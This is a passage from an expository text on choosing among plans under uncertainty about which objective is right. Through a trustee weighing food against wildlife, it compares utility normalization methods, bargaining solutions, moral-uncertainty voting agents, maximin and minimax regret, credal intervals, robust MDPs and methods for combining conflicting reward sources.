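The trustee prefers plan B at even odds partly because the advisers scored wildlife from 0 to 10. If they had used a scale from 0 to 20, every wildlife score would be twice as high. The plans, and all lotteries over them, would still rank the same for wildlife, but the expected utilities at p = 0.5 would change.

| Plan | Value pair with U2 doubled | Expected utility at p = 0.5 |
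|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 |
| B | (8, 12) | 10 |
| E | (5, 14) | 9.5 |
| C | (3, 18) | 10.5 |
| D | (0, 20) | 10 |

Plan C now comes first, although nothing has changed in the valley or in the evidence about the will.

### The zero and the unit

An agent's preferences within one objective determine its utility function except for the zero and the unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves those preferences unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather unchanged.

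The zero point of the wildlife scale doesn't affect the trustee's choice. Adding 5 to every wildlife score adds (1 − p)·5 to the expected utility of every plan, so the same plan is still best. The shortfall also stays the same, because the highest wildlife score rises by 5 too.

The unit does matter. Multiplying U2 by k has the same effect on the choice as keeping the original scores and replacing the credence with an effective weight on food of

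w = p / (p + k·(1 − p)).

At even odds, doubling U2 lowers this weight from 1/2 to 1/3, where C is best. The trustee would choose A if k were below 1/3 and D if k were above 3. So at even odds, each of the four supported plans is best for some value of k. The frontier can't be used to choose the unit, because changing the unit only stretches the diagram and leaves the same policies undominated.

Armstrong's robot is even more sensitive, because its credence in the left-hand reward is only 50.1 per cent. If a turn on the right-hand square were worth 1.01 points instead of 1, the robot would go right and stay there.

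Sometimes a shared measure, such as money, could set the exchange rate between the two objectives. Suppose the landowner's letters showed how much she would have paid for a point of food if she meant food, and for a point of wildlife if she meant wildlife. The trustee could then compare the two in money, assuming that a pound mattered equally to her in either case.

Such anchors can conflict. Average utilitarianism aims for the highest average wellbeing and total utilitarianism for the highest sum. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, considers someone who is much more confident in the average view than in the total view. If this person assumes the two views agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view will decide almost every real choice about population size, because billions of people are at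 stake. If the person assumes the views agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, the average view will decide almost everything, even for someone who thinks it much less likely.

### Taking the units from the options

Another approach is to choose units that make the two objectives' scores equally spread out over the available options. Equal range measures spread by the gap between the best and worst scores, and equal variance measures it by the average squared distance from the mean. Stuart Armstrong defines both equal range and a "max-mean" method, which uses the gap between the best score and the mean, in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*. The economist Amartya Sen had suggested a rule that amounts to using the gap between the mean and the worst score.

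The trustee's five plans, weighted equally, have a mean score of 5.2 for food and 6.4 for wildlife. Each method divides an objective's scores by a measure of their spread, and the equal-variance method uses the standard deviation.

| Method | Spread of food | Spread of wildlife | Plan B is best for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 10 | 10 | from 0.375 to 0.75 |
| Equal variance | 3.54 | 3.50 | from 0.378 to 0.752 |
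| Best minus mean | 4.8 | 3.6 | from 0.444 to 0.8 |
| Mean minus worst | 5.2 | 6.4 | from 0.328 to 0.709 |

At even odds all four methods select B. At p = 0.4, the best-minus-mean method selects C and the others select B.

Equal range is the simplest method, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart defended a version of it for moral theories. Its weakness is that only the two most extreme options set the scale. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Equal range makes the wrong of lying on the second theory as large as the whole range of value on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her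 credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

Equalising the theories' variances reduces this effect. A theory that sorts nearly all options into "forbidden" and "permitted" has a high variance for its range, so equalising shrinks the gap between its two groups.

The argument for best minus mean is that it measures how much an agent can gain by pursuing the objective instead of picking a policy at random. But the method treats an objective and its opposite differently. Most of the trustee's plans are good for wildlife, so the best is only 3.6 above the mean. For someone who wanted as little wildlife as possible, the best plan would be 6.4 above the mean, and a point of wildlife would count for little more than half as much. Mean minus worst has the same fault, with the two gaps swapped.

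### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equal variance. They want objectives with equal credence to have equal influence over decisions, which they call "equal say", and give two arguments that this requires equal variances.

The first argument is geometrical. With n options, an objective's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. An objective that gives every option the same score can't affect the choice, and the points for all such objectives form a straight line. The distance from this line measures how much an objective can influence the choice. The nearest point on the line replaces each score with the mean, so the distance is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, which is proportional to the standard deviation. For the trustee, the distances are 7.92 for food and 7.82 for wildlife. The conclusion depends on using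 Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest single deviation, the same argument supports equal range.

The second argument comes from voting theory. Suppose an objective gains a tiny amount of credence while the rest of the agent's credences are unknown. The chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between their scores on that objective. The reversal raises the score on that objective by the same gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Equalising expected gains across objectives therefore means equalising the variances of their scores. Someone who cared only about the chance of changing the decision would instead equalise the average gap between pairs of options.

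Equal say is easier to justify for two heirs than for a trustee in doubt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that some theories may have more at stake. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories actually compare. If the landowner would have cared mildly about food but passionately about wildlife, equal variance removes a difference that the trustee should consider.

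### Which options count

The results of all these methods depend on which options are listed. Suppose a company offers to turn the valley into a quarry, which would score 0 for food and −25 for wildlife. Every approved plan dominates the quarry, so nobody would choose it. But the range of wildlife scores grows from 10 to 35, so each point of wildlife counts for less. At even odds, the effective weight on food becomes 0.78 with equal range and 0.76 with equal variance, and the trustee switches from B to A, which means ploughing every field.

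Measuring the spread only over undominated options removes the quarry's influence, but not the influence of other plans the trustee would reject. If the court withdraws plan A, food scores run from 0 to 8 and wildlife scores from 6 to 10. With equal range, the effective weight on food at even odds then falls to one third, and the trustee switches from B to C.

Equal variance also depends on how many times an option is listed. At p = 0.74 the trustee chooses B, but if the court lists plan A twice, once with red tractors and once with green ones, the weight on food rises from 0.738 to 0.754 and the trustee chooses A. Duplicates don't affect equal range. Armstrong uses indifference to such clones as one test of a method. Another test is whether an observation that is irrelevant to every objective can affect the result.

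Equal variance can fail that test too. Suppose the agent's decision has a one-half probability of mattering only for food, and otherwise matters only for wildlife, with a score of 0 or 10 in either case. The food and wildlife scores then have equal variance across all policies. If the agent sees a coin toss before it decides about food, policies that respond to the coin get middling expected food scores. This halves the variance for food and raises its effective weight from 0.5 to 0.59 when credence is split evenly between the two objectives.

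Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which set the units separately for each decision, from broad ones, which set them once for all the decisions the agent might face. Narrow methods leave out how much is at stake. If the court offered only A and B, any narrow method would give both objectives the same gap between A and B, and a trustee with p = 0.51 would give up six points of wildlife for two of food.

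With three objectives, narrow methods can also lead to cyclic choices. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in an objective that ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst, 0.3 in one that ranks them X, Z, Y, and 0.3 in one that ranks them Y, X, Z. When offered two options at a time, the agent chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

Broad methods avoid these problems but are hard to apply, because the agent must know roughly where an option lies among all the options it might ever have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want to define the correct choice, not provide a practical procedure.

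The best option can also depend on when the trustee sets the units. In the discussion of *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a reader raises the problem of setting units while the size of the universe is still uncertain. The trustee could face a small version of this problem. Suppose there is an even chance that a survey will find a spring that makes every wildlife score nine times as high. If the trustee equalises the ranges after the survey, B is best at even odds whether or not there is a spring. If the trustee sets the units beforehand, from the expected ranges of 10 and 50, C is best if there is a spring and A if there is not. Setting the units beforehand puts wildlife first when there is most to gain for it, but leaves it with nothing if there is no spring.

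### Bargaining instead of adding

Bargaining theory does without a common unit. It treats the objectives as two parties who receive a pair of scores (d1, d2), the disagreement point, if they fail to agree. John Nash's solution is the policy that maximises the product of the two gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the idea to a single person's doubts about morality. The credences enter as exponents, so that the agent maximises

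(u1 − d1)^p · (u2 − d2)^(1 − p).

Doubling U2 doubles u2 − d2 for every policy, which multiplies every product by 2^(1 − p) and leaves the choice unchanged. The exponents also keep the choice the same if the agent splits one objective into two identical copies and divides that objective's credence between them.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0) and even odds, the trustee can compare plans by the product u1·u2. Plan B scores 48, E scores 35, C scores 27, and A and D score 0. No lottery scores higher than B, so B is the Nash solution. B remains the solution for credences from 0.444 to 0.8. At p = 0.9 the solution is an even lottery between A and B, with utilities (9, 3), whereas maximising expected utility on the advisers' scale gives A. The Nash method maximises the weighted product that Demski mentioned, with the zero of each scale as the disagreement point.

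Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They measure each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could get, and choose the undominated point where the two fractions are equal. Starting from (0, 0), with the ideal point at (10, 10), the result is (6.75, 6.75), a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of B and a 25 per cent chance of C. Doubling U2 changes the scores to (6.75, 13.5) but leaves the lottery the same. Maximising the lower of the two scores also gives this lottery before U2 is doubled, but that rule depends on the units. The original Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not use a credence.

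Without plan A, the Nash solution stays at B, because removing an unselected option can't change it while the disagreement point is fixed. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (5.84, 7.30), because the highest achievable value for food has fallen to 8.

### What the disagreement point decides

Bargaining avoids the question of units but raises another one. When two people negotiate, the disagreement point is what happens if they walk away. Nothing corresponds to that inside a single mind, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

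- the worst score on each objective, taken over all options or only over undominated ones;
- the result of picking an objective at random, with the credences as chances, and doing what is best for it;
- some outside default, such as doing nothing.

For the trustee at even odds, taking the worst scores as the default gives (0, 0), and taking the random pick gives (5, 5). From (5, 5), the Nash solution is a lottery worth (7.33, 6.4), with a 13 per cent chance of C. If the default were a neglected estate worth (0, 5), the solution would be worth (4.83, 7.9), with a 63 per cent chance of C, because the party that loses less if bargaining fails gets more of what it wants.

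The quarry can also affect the bargaining result. If the disagreement point is the worst score over all options, it becomes (0, −25), and the Nash solution shifts from B to a lottery worth (9.17, 2.5). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with a grant-maker who receives a hopeless application to inject rats with random chemicals. Taking the worst scores only over undominated options solves the problem for bargaining, and measuring the spread only over those options solves it for equal range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that neither approach has an advantage here.

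A more serious difficulty is that the Nash solution depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. The choice about the money matters much more under the utilitarian theory, while the choice about killing matters much more under the common-sense one.

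| Jenny's combined choice | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, with −10 on each theory as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the second row. If she treats it as two decisions, she should toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of (0, 0) and is far worse on both theories than the combined choice. Adding expected utilities gives the same answer either way, provided she sets the units once for both decisions. A narrow method, which sets them separately, would make each choice a tie and so give her no better guidance.

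The Nash solution also favours compromise in a peculiar way. Maximising the product is the same as maximising

p·log(u1 − d1) + (1 − p)·log(u2 − d2),

and the logarithm makes a loss on one objective hurt more than an equal gain on the other helps. That is why Demski's rule splits the budget in proportion to the credences on a straight frontier. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this kind of split intuitively attractive for charitable donations in many cases, and report that some philanthropists already do something like it.

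But the product depends only on expected scores, so a donor who gives 60 per cent of a budget to one charity and 40 per cent to another does no better, by this measure, than one who gives the whole budget to one of the two, chosen at random with those probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the random choice.

Bargaining is attractive partly because it seems less prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. In 2019 and in their 2023 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless leaned towards maximising expected value with suitable units. In the 2024 journal version, they call it an open question which approach is better.

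### Voting between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built learning agents that must act on two moral theories at once. Their environments are small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes and harms someone else. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes.

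They first showed that, without a common scale, rescaling one theory's scores can change the agent's choice. In their simplest trolley problem, the agent can flip a switch so that the trolley hits one bystander instead of X people. Flipping it scores −1 on both theories, and doing nothing scores −X on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. When X is 5, an agent that maximises the credence-weighted sum of the scores flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. Changing the deontological penalty from −1 to −10 expresses the same preferences but raises the threshold to 0.71.

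Ecoffet and Lehman compared two remedies. In Nash voting, named after Nash equilibrium rather than the Nash bargaining solution, each theory has its own learning agent with a budget of votes. At every step the agents vote for or against each action, and the program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. In variance voting, the program calculates each theory's expected future score for every action, divides it by the typical spread of that theory's scores, and adds the results, weighted by credence. This spread is averaged over the situations the agent meets, so in the terms above variance voting is closer to a broad method than a narrow one.

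In the simplest version, the stakes didn't affect the outcome of Nash voting. The theory with the higher credence won whether X was 2 or 10, because both voters spent their whole budget on their favourite action. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the voters saved some of their budget for the second trolley, and the stakes did affect the outcome. With variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome in both cases.

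Another version tested compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| Action | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the counterpart of plan B. If we take these scores at face value and set X to 5, diverting has the highest weighted sum when the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. Nash voting practically never did, because the voting agent for the theory with more credence could always force its preferred option. It occasionally chose this compromise when the voting agents had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

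Variance voting failed in a case like the quarry. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it increased the utilitarian spread much more than the deontological one. As a result, over a wide range of credences, the agent stopped flipping the switch and let the trolley hit the X people. Nash voting was unaffected. The program could delete dominated actions first, but the problem would return if a third theory assigned doomsday a high value, even if the credence in that theory were tiny.

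In a final version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Lying without pushing is worse than doing nothing on the deontological theory and no better on the utilitarian one, yet an agent trained by a standard method often lied and then did not push. The method estimated the utilitarian value of the lie as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but the deontological theory outvoted it there. This mistake arises only when decisions come in sequence, and variance voting largely avoids it because it estimates each theory's future score under the policy the agent will actually follow.

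These results illustrate how the methods behave but don't establish how reliable they are. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once. Nash voting often failed to settle, and for the unstable runs they chose the plot they judged closest to equilibrium. They also constructed a problem in which their variance-voting algorithm can never settle, because each choice changes the spreads in a way that favours the other choice.

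### When there is no common scale

Several philosophers think that the amounts of value assigned by different moral theories can rarely or never be compared. John Broome, for instance, holds that most theories of value have incomparable units. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that people are sometimes torn between goals they cannot trade off at all. He thinks a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing makes no conceptual sense. A rate that looks reasonable for today's population would let the total swamp the average if the population grew much larger.

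If food and wildlife have no common scale, then "plan B has an expected utility of 7 at even odds" has no meaning, and neither does a shortfall of 3. The value function V(p) is undefined until someone chooses a rate. Without a rate, we can still say that B achieves 80 per cent of the available range for food if the landowner meant food, and 60 per cent of the range for wildlife if she meant wildlife. But averaging those figures to get 70 per cent would amount to choosing the equal-range rate. Dominance still makes sense, and E is not the best plan at any credence, whatever the rate. But if every rate is acceptable, each of the other four plans is best for some rate at every credence strictly between 0 and 1.

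Knowing the rate roughly can still help. If a point of wildlife is worth between half a point and two points of food, then at even odds the best plan is B or C, so the trustee can reject A and D.

The result of averaging over the possible rates may depend on which unit stays fixed. Suppose a point of wildlife is equally likely to be worth a quarter of a point of food or four points. Measured in food, a point of wildlife is worth 2.125 points on average, and C is best at even odds. Measured in wildlife, a point of food is worth four points or a quarter of a point, which also averages 2.125, and B is best.

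Eckersley would let an objective leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent that faces such a pair could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better one, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal, though some will be workable in a given application.

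## Choosing without a credence

Even if food and wildlife can be measured on a common scale, the trustee may have no credence to weight them by, or may not trust the one they have. One remedy is the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli in the seventeenth century. It treats the two objectives as equally likely, which selects plan B on the advisers' scale. But the result depends on how the trustee lists the possibilities. If the trustee instead lists grain, fruit, meat, milk and wildlife as what the landowner might have meant, equal odds give food a probability of four fifths. If each plan's food score applies to all four foods, the trustee then switches to plan A.

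### The best guaranteed score

Maximin ranks policies by the lower of their two expected utilities. This is 6 for B, 5 for E, 3 for C, and 0 for A and D, so B ranks first. A lottery with a 75 per cent chance of B and a 25 per cent chance of C does better, because it has an expected utility of 6.75 on both objectives.

Lotteries never raise V(p), the best expected utility at credence p, but they can raise the guarantee. B is weaker on wildlife and C is weaker on food, so a lottery between them evens out the expected scores.

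The guarantee concerns expected utility, so it covers doubt about the objective but not the luck of the draw or the curlews.

### Why the guarantee equals the lowest value of V

V(p) is lowest at p = 0.375, where it is also 6.75. For any policy and any credence,

the lower of u1 and u2 ≤ p·u1 + (1 − p)·u2 ≤ V(p).

The first inequality holds because an average can't be below the lower of the two numbers, and the second because V is the maximum over all policies. So no policy can guarantee more than the lowest value of V. John von Neumann's minimax theorem adds that, with finitely many policies and lotteries over them, some policy guarantees exactly that much:

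max over policies of (min over p of expected utility) = min over p of V(p).

At p = 0.375, B and C tie for best, with slopes of 2 and −6. The lottery's slope is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−6) = 0, so its line is horizontal, touching V at V's lowest point, and the lottery is worth 6.75 whatever the credence. Without lotteries, none of the trustee's lines is flat, and the most the trustee can guarantee is 6.

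The theorem comes from the study of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the opponent would choose the objective, making food right with probability 0.375 to keep the trustee's score as low as possible. In a 1957 chapter on decisions under uncertainty, Luce and Raiffa call this interpretation often misleading. A real opponent has a reason to choose the least favourable probability, but the landowner had no such reason when she wrote her will. They add that maximin may still be reasonable where conservatism makes sense.

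### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, in 1951. A policy's regret on an objective is the best available score on that objective minus the policy's own score. The rule is to choose the policy whose larger regret on the two objectives is smallest.

Both of the trustee's objectives have a best score of 10, so a policy's larger regret is 10 minus its lower score. The two rules therefore choose the same lottery, with a regret of 3.25 on each objective. This regret is also the maximum of the shortfall L(p), for the same reason that the best guarantee is the minimum of V. The rules agree whenever the two objectives have equal best scores.

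Doubling U2 separates them.

| Plan | Value pair | Lower score | Regrets | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | (0, 20) | 20 |
| B | (8, 12) | 8 | (2, 8) | 8 |
| E | (5, 14) | 5 | (5, 6) | 6 |
| C | (3, 18) | 3 | (7, 2) | 7 |
| D | (0, 20) | 0 | (10, 0) | 10 |

With lotteries, maximin now gives A a chance of 2/7 and B a chance of 5/7, for an expected score of about 8.57 on each objective. Minimax regret gives B a chance of 5/11 and C a chance of 6/11, for an expected regret of about 4.73 on each. Doubling U2 moved the two choices in opposite directions. The maximin lottery trades wildlife for food because food is now B's lower score, while the minimax regret lottery trades food for wildlife because wildlife losses are now twice as large. Both rules therefore depend on the units, as expected utility does.

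Without lotteries, minimax regret selects E, which isn't the best plan at any credence.

### Bonuses and withdrawn plans

Maximin also depends on the zero of each scale. Suppose a charity promises to add 5 points of wildlife on the original scale, whichever plan the trustee adopts. Maximin then switches to a lottery with a 3/8 chance of A and a 5/8 chance of B, worth 8.75 on each objective. Minimax regret's choice doesn't change, because the best wildlife score also rises by 5. Luce and Raiffa present a similar argument for regret, in which a cash bonus that doesn't depend on the choice should not affect it. Someone who cares about how bad things can get might reply that the charity has made the wildlife case less worrying.

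The weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. On the original scale and without lotteries, the rule selects B, whose larger regret is 4. If the court withdraws plan A, the best food score falls to 8. B's regrets are then 0 and 4, while E's are both 3, so the rule switches to E. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of dependence a very serious objection.

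One way to avoid it is to compare plans two at a time and measure regret only within each pair. With two objectives, this amounts to ranking plans by their total scores. When each plan is better on one objective, each plan's regret is the other's advantage, so the plan with the larger advantage has both the smaller regret and the higher total. The trustee is then back to giving the two objectives even odds. Luce and Raiffa show that with three possible states, the comparisons can go in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

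Leonid Hurwicz's rule is less pessimistic than maximin. It takes a weighted average of each policy's lower and higher scores, and a more cautious agent puts more weight on the lower score. With a weight of 0.2 on the lower score, A and D tie for first place at 8. Tossing a coin between them has expected scores of (5, 5), so it rates only 5, even though the trustee would end up with A or D.

These examples fit a theorem that Luce and Raiffa state, drawing mainly on Chernoff's work. They consider rules that always give an answer, never choose a dominated option, and ignore how the options are labelled. The theorem makes three further demands:

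- new options can't make a rejected option acceptable, and can displace an accepted one only if a new option is itself acceptable;
- payoffs that don't depend on the choice can't affect it;
- if two options are acceptable, so is any lottery between them.

Any rule that meets all these conditions chooses only options that are best for one fixed set of probabilities. Maximin violates the condition about payoffs, minimax regret violates the one about new options, and Hurwicz's rule usually violates the one about lotteries. Wei Dai objects that an agent can choose undominated policies from every menu with different weights each time. The conditions rule this out because the probabilities must stay the same when new options appear, but they don't determine what the probabilities should be.

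### An interval of credences

The trustee may know something about the will but be unable to settle on one credence. Suppose the estate papers support any credence from 0.2 to 0.6. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) examines three rules for choosing in such cases. Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the interval is highest. E-admissibility allows any option that is best for at least one credence in the interval. Maximality rules out an option only if a single alternative is better at every credence in the interval.

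Without lotteries, the last two rules disagree about plan E.

| Plan | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.6 | Best at some credence? | Does one rival beat it throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | No | Yes, B |
| B | 6.4 | 7.2 | Yes | No |
| E | 6.6 | 5.8 | No | No |
| C | 7.8 | 5.4 | Yes | No |
| D | 8 | 4 | Yes | No |

E is better than B at 0.2 and better than C and D at 0.6, so it passes the maximality test. But C beats E at every credence below 0.5, and B beats E at every credence above 0.25, so E is not best at any credence. E passes only because maximality compares it with one option at a time. If the interval were 0.3 to 0.6, B alone would eliminate E.

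Schervish and colleagues illustrate the difference with options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) and credences from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality accepts all three options, while E-admissibility rejects only the third. Γ-maximin chooses the third, because its expected value is 0.4 at every credence, while the expected value of each of the others could be as low as 0.25.

If lotteries are available and the interval includes its endpoints, maximality and E-admissibility accept the same options, a result Schervish and colleagues credit to Peter Walley. Both rules then reject E because a lottery dominates it.

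When there are infinitely many policies, it matters whether the set of credences includes its endpoints. Suppose the options form the quarter disc of radius 10 and the set contains every credence strictly above 0.5. The even compromise, worth about (7.07, 7.07), is the best policy only at exactly 0.5, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality accepts it, because every rival is worse at credences close enough to 0.5. Schervish and colleagues give an example of this kind with two states, and another with only three options, which needs three states and a set of probabilities that lacks part of its boundary. In these cases E-admissibility uses information that pairwise comparisons leave out.

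None of the three rules can lead an agent to accept a finite set of bets that is certain to lose money overall, provided the agent accepts a bet only when the rule makes it strictly preferable to not betting. E-admissibility has the further advantage of never permitting a lottery between two rejected options. But it permits B, C and D, and gives the trustee no way to choose among them. Isaac Levi, one of the paper's authors, then adds further tests, such as comparing worst cases. Of these three plans, B has the highest worst case over the interval, at 6.4.

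### Caution against evidence

A trustee who uses maximin chooses the lottery worth 6.75 even if the papers strongly suggest that the landowner meant food. At p = 0.9, plan A is worth 9 and plan B is worth 7.8. Luce and Raiffa report an example in which one act is worth 0 or 100, depending on the state, and the other is always worth 1. Maximin selects the second act, and would do so even if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million.

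The argument for maximin is that credences can be wrong, and its lottery has an expected utility of 6.75 whatever the credence. A trustee who acts on a credence of 0.9 and ploughs every field scores 0 if the landowner meant wildlife. But the possibility of error alone doesn't justify maximin. Plan A is worth more than the lottery whenever the right credence is above 0.675, and B is worth more whenever it is above 0.375. A trustee whose estimate is 0.9 should therefore prefer the lottery to B only if the right credence could plausibly be below 0.375.

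Γ-maximin takes evidence into account, but the evidence affects the choice only if it excludes the least favourable credence. With lotteries, the best guarantee over an interval of credences is the lowest value of V in that interval. For credences from 0.2 to 0.6, this is still 6.75, at p = 0.375, and the rule chooses the same lottery as it would with no evidence. For credences from 0.5 to 0.7, it chooses B, which is worth at least 7.

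### Worst cases over several reward models

Maximin can also guide an agent that acts repeatedly. In a Markov decision process, each action affects the agent's reward and its next state. Suppose the agent knows how its actions affect the state, but knows only that the right reward function is on a finite list. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the agent can then find the policy with the best worst-case total reward by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program maximises a number t, subject to the policy's total reward being at least t for every reward function on the list. The program is linear because total reward is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state.

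As in the trustee's case, the best policy may require randomizing. For example, an agent might have two actions, one that gives a point each time and one that gives nothing, without knowing which is which. Always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, but tossing a coin at every step guarantees half a point per step in expectation. If each reward counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, the expected total is 5 points.

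This assumes that the agent can't see its rewards. If it can, one step reveals which action gives the reward, and the expected total rises to 9.5. This increase depends on the list containing only these two reward functions. If every mixture of them is also possible, each action might give half a point, and the total is 5 whatever the agent does. Grand-Clément proves more generally that observing rewards doesn't improve the best guarantee when the set of possible reward functions is convex and compact.

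The best worst-case policy can also depend on where the agent starts. In another example, the reward functions depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. The best action in the first state gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent that is certain to start in the second state should always take the safe action. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, and only the first step counts, its best plan is to take the risky action half the time in the second state. This hedges against a high t, which lowers the reward in the first state but raises the reward of the risky action. Once the agent learns it is in the second state, it would want to abandon this plan and take the safe action. An agent with a fixed probability distribution over t would have no reason to change its plan.

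Maximin can choose a dominated policy. For example, it ranks policies worth (6, 6) and (6, 9) equally, although the second dominates the first. Grand-Clément shows that at least one maximin policy is undominated if the achievable set is compact, and that choosing the tied policy with the highest total will find one. If the candidate models disagree about how actions change the state, as well as about the rewards, finding the best worst-case policy becomes NP-hard in general, even with two models, so no known method is efficient in every case.

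### When two sources conflict

An agent may distrust its credence because its sources contradict each other. Suppose one of the landowner's letters favours food by 999 to 1, and her account books favour wildlife by 99 to 1. If the sources are independent and the trustee starts from even odds, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios to give odds of about 10 to 1 for food, or a credence of 0.91, so the trustee ploughs every field. But at least one source is probably much less reliable than its ratio implies, and the result depends on exactly how much each ratio overstates the evidence.

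In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study this problem for a machine that has inferred two conflicting reward functions. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she usually eats cake. Every possible reward function makes at least one of these observations very unlikely. Multiplying the likelihoods therefore gives every reward function a low score, and rescaling the scores to add up to one probably produces nonsense. They think the machine should become less certain instead.

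Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) builds a wider distribution from the behaviour that the two reward functions lead to. It draws a random fraction b and simulates a set of behaviours, with a fraction b coming from pursuing the first reward function and the rest from pursuing the second. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set as the work of one agent. Repeating this with different values of b produces a distribution over reward functions. The behaviour they lead to ranges, on average, from that of one original reward function to that of the other.

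If the reward functions from both sources lead to the same behaviour in some respect, so does every reward function in the distribution. Under the paper's model of near-optimal behaviour, pursuing any reward function in the distribution also gives at least as much true reward as pursuing the worse of the two original ones, though this guarantee is weak if both are bad.

The wider distribution helps only if the agent can learn more later or uses a cautious rule. An agent that acts once and maximises expected reward needs only the average reward function, so widening the distribution around the same average doesn't change what it does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider an agent that can gather more information and should keep its options open in the meantime.

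A test of MIRD used a small simulated kitchen and a planner that penalises actions that would make the possible rewards harder to achieve later. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One reward function gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Adding the two functions made the agent produce cake or toast straight away. With MIRD it made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta.

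A variant called MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual parts of each reward function. It simulates behaviour for every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. One of these values only pasta, because it takes a zero weight for cake from one source and a zero weight for toast from the other. With MIRD-IF, the agent left the flour alone, which is better if both sources may have overrated their favourite dish but wastes time if one of them is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that every method must trade robustness to such errors against useful guidance on how to act. They recommend MIRD when the agent has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward function.

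## Learning which objective is right

The kitchen robot stopped at dough while it waited to find out which dish to make. So far, the trustee has had no such reason to wait, because nothing they could observe was evidence of what the landowner meant. Suppose a historian now offers to read the landowner's letters and report either "food" or "wildlife". The report has an 80 per cent chance of being right, whichever the landowner meant.

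The trustee can now pick one plan for each possible report, which makes 25 policies instead of five. One policy is to carry out A after "food" and D after "wildlife". If the landowner meant food, the trustee runs A with probability 0.8 and scores 10, and otherwise runs D and scores 0, for an average of 8. The average is also 8 if she meant wildlife, so the policy is worth (8, 8). No lottery over the original plans can match it, because their two scores add up to at most 14, while this policy's add up to 16.

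| Plan after "food" | Plan after "wildlife" | Value pair | Best for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | (0, 10) | from 0 to 0.08 |
| C | D | (2.4, 9.8) | from 0.08 to 0.13 |
| B | D | (6.4, 9.2) | from 0.13 to 0.43 |
| A | D | (8, 8) | from 0.43 to 0.57 |
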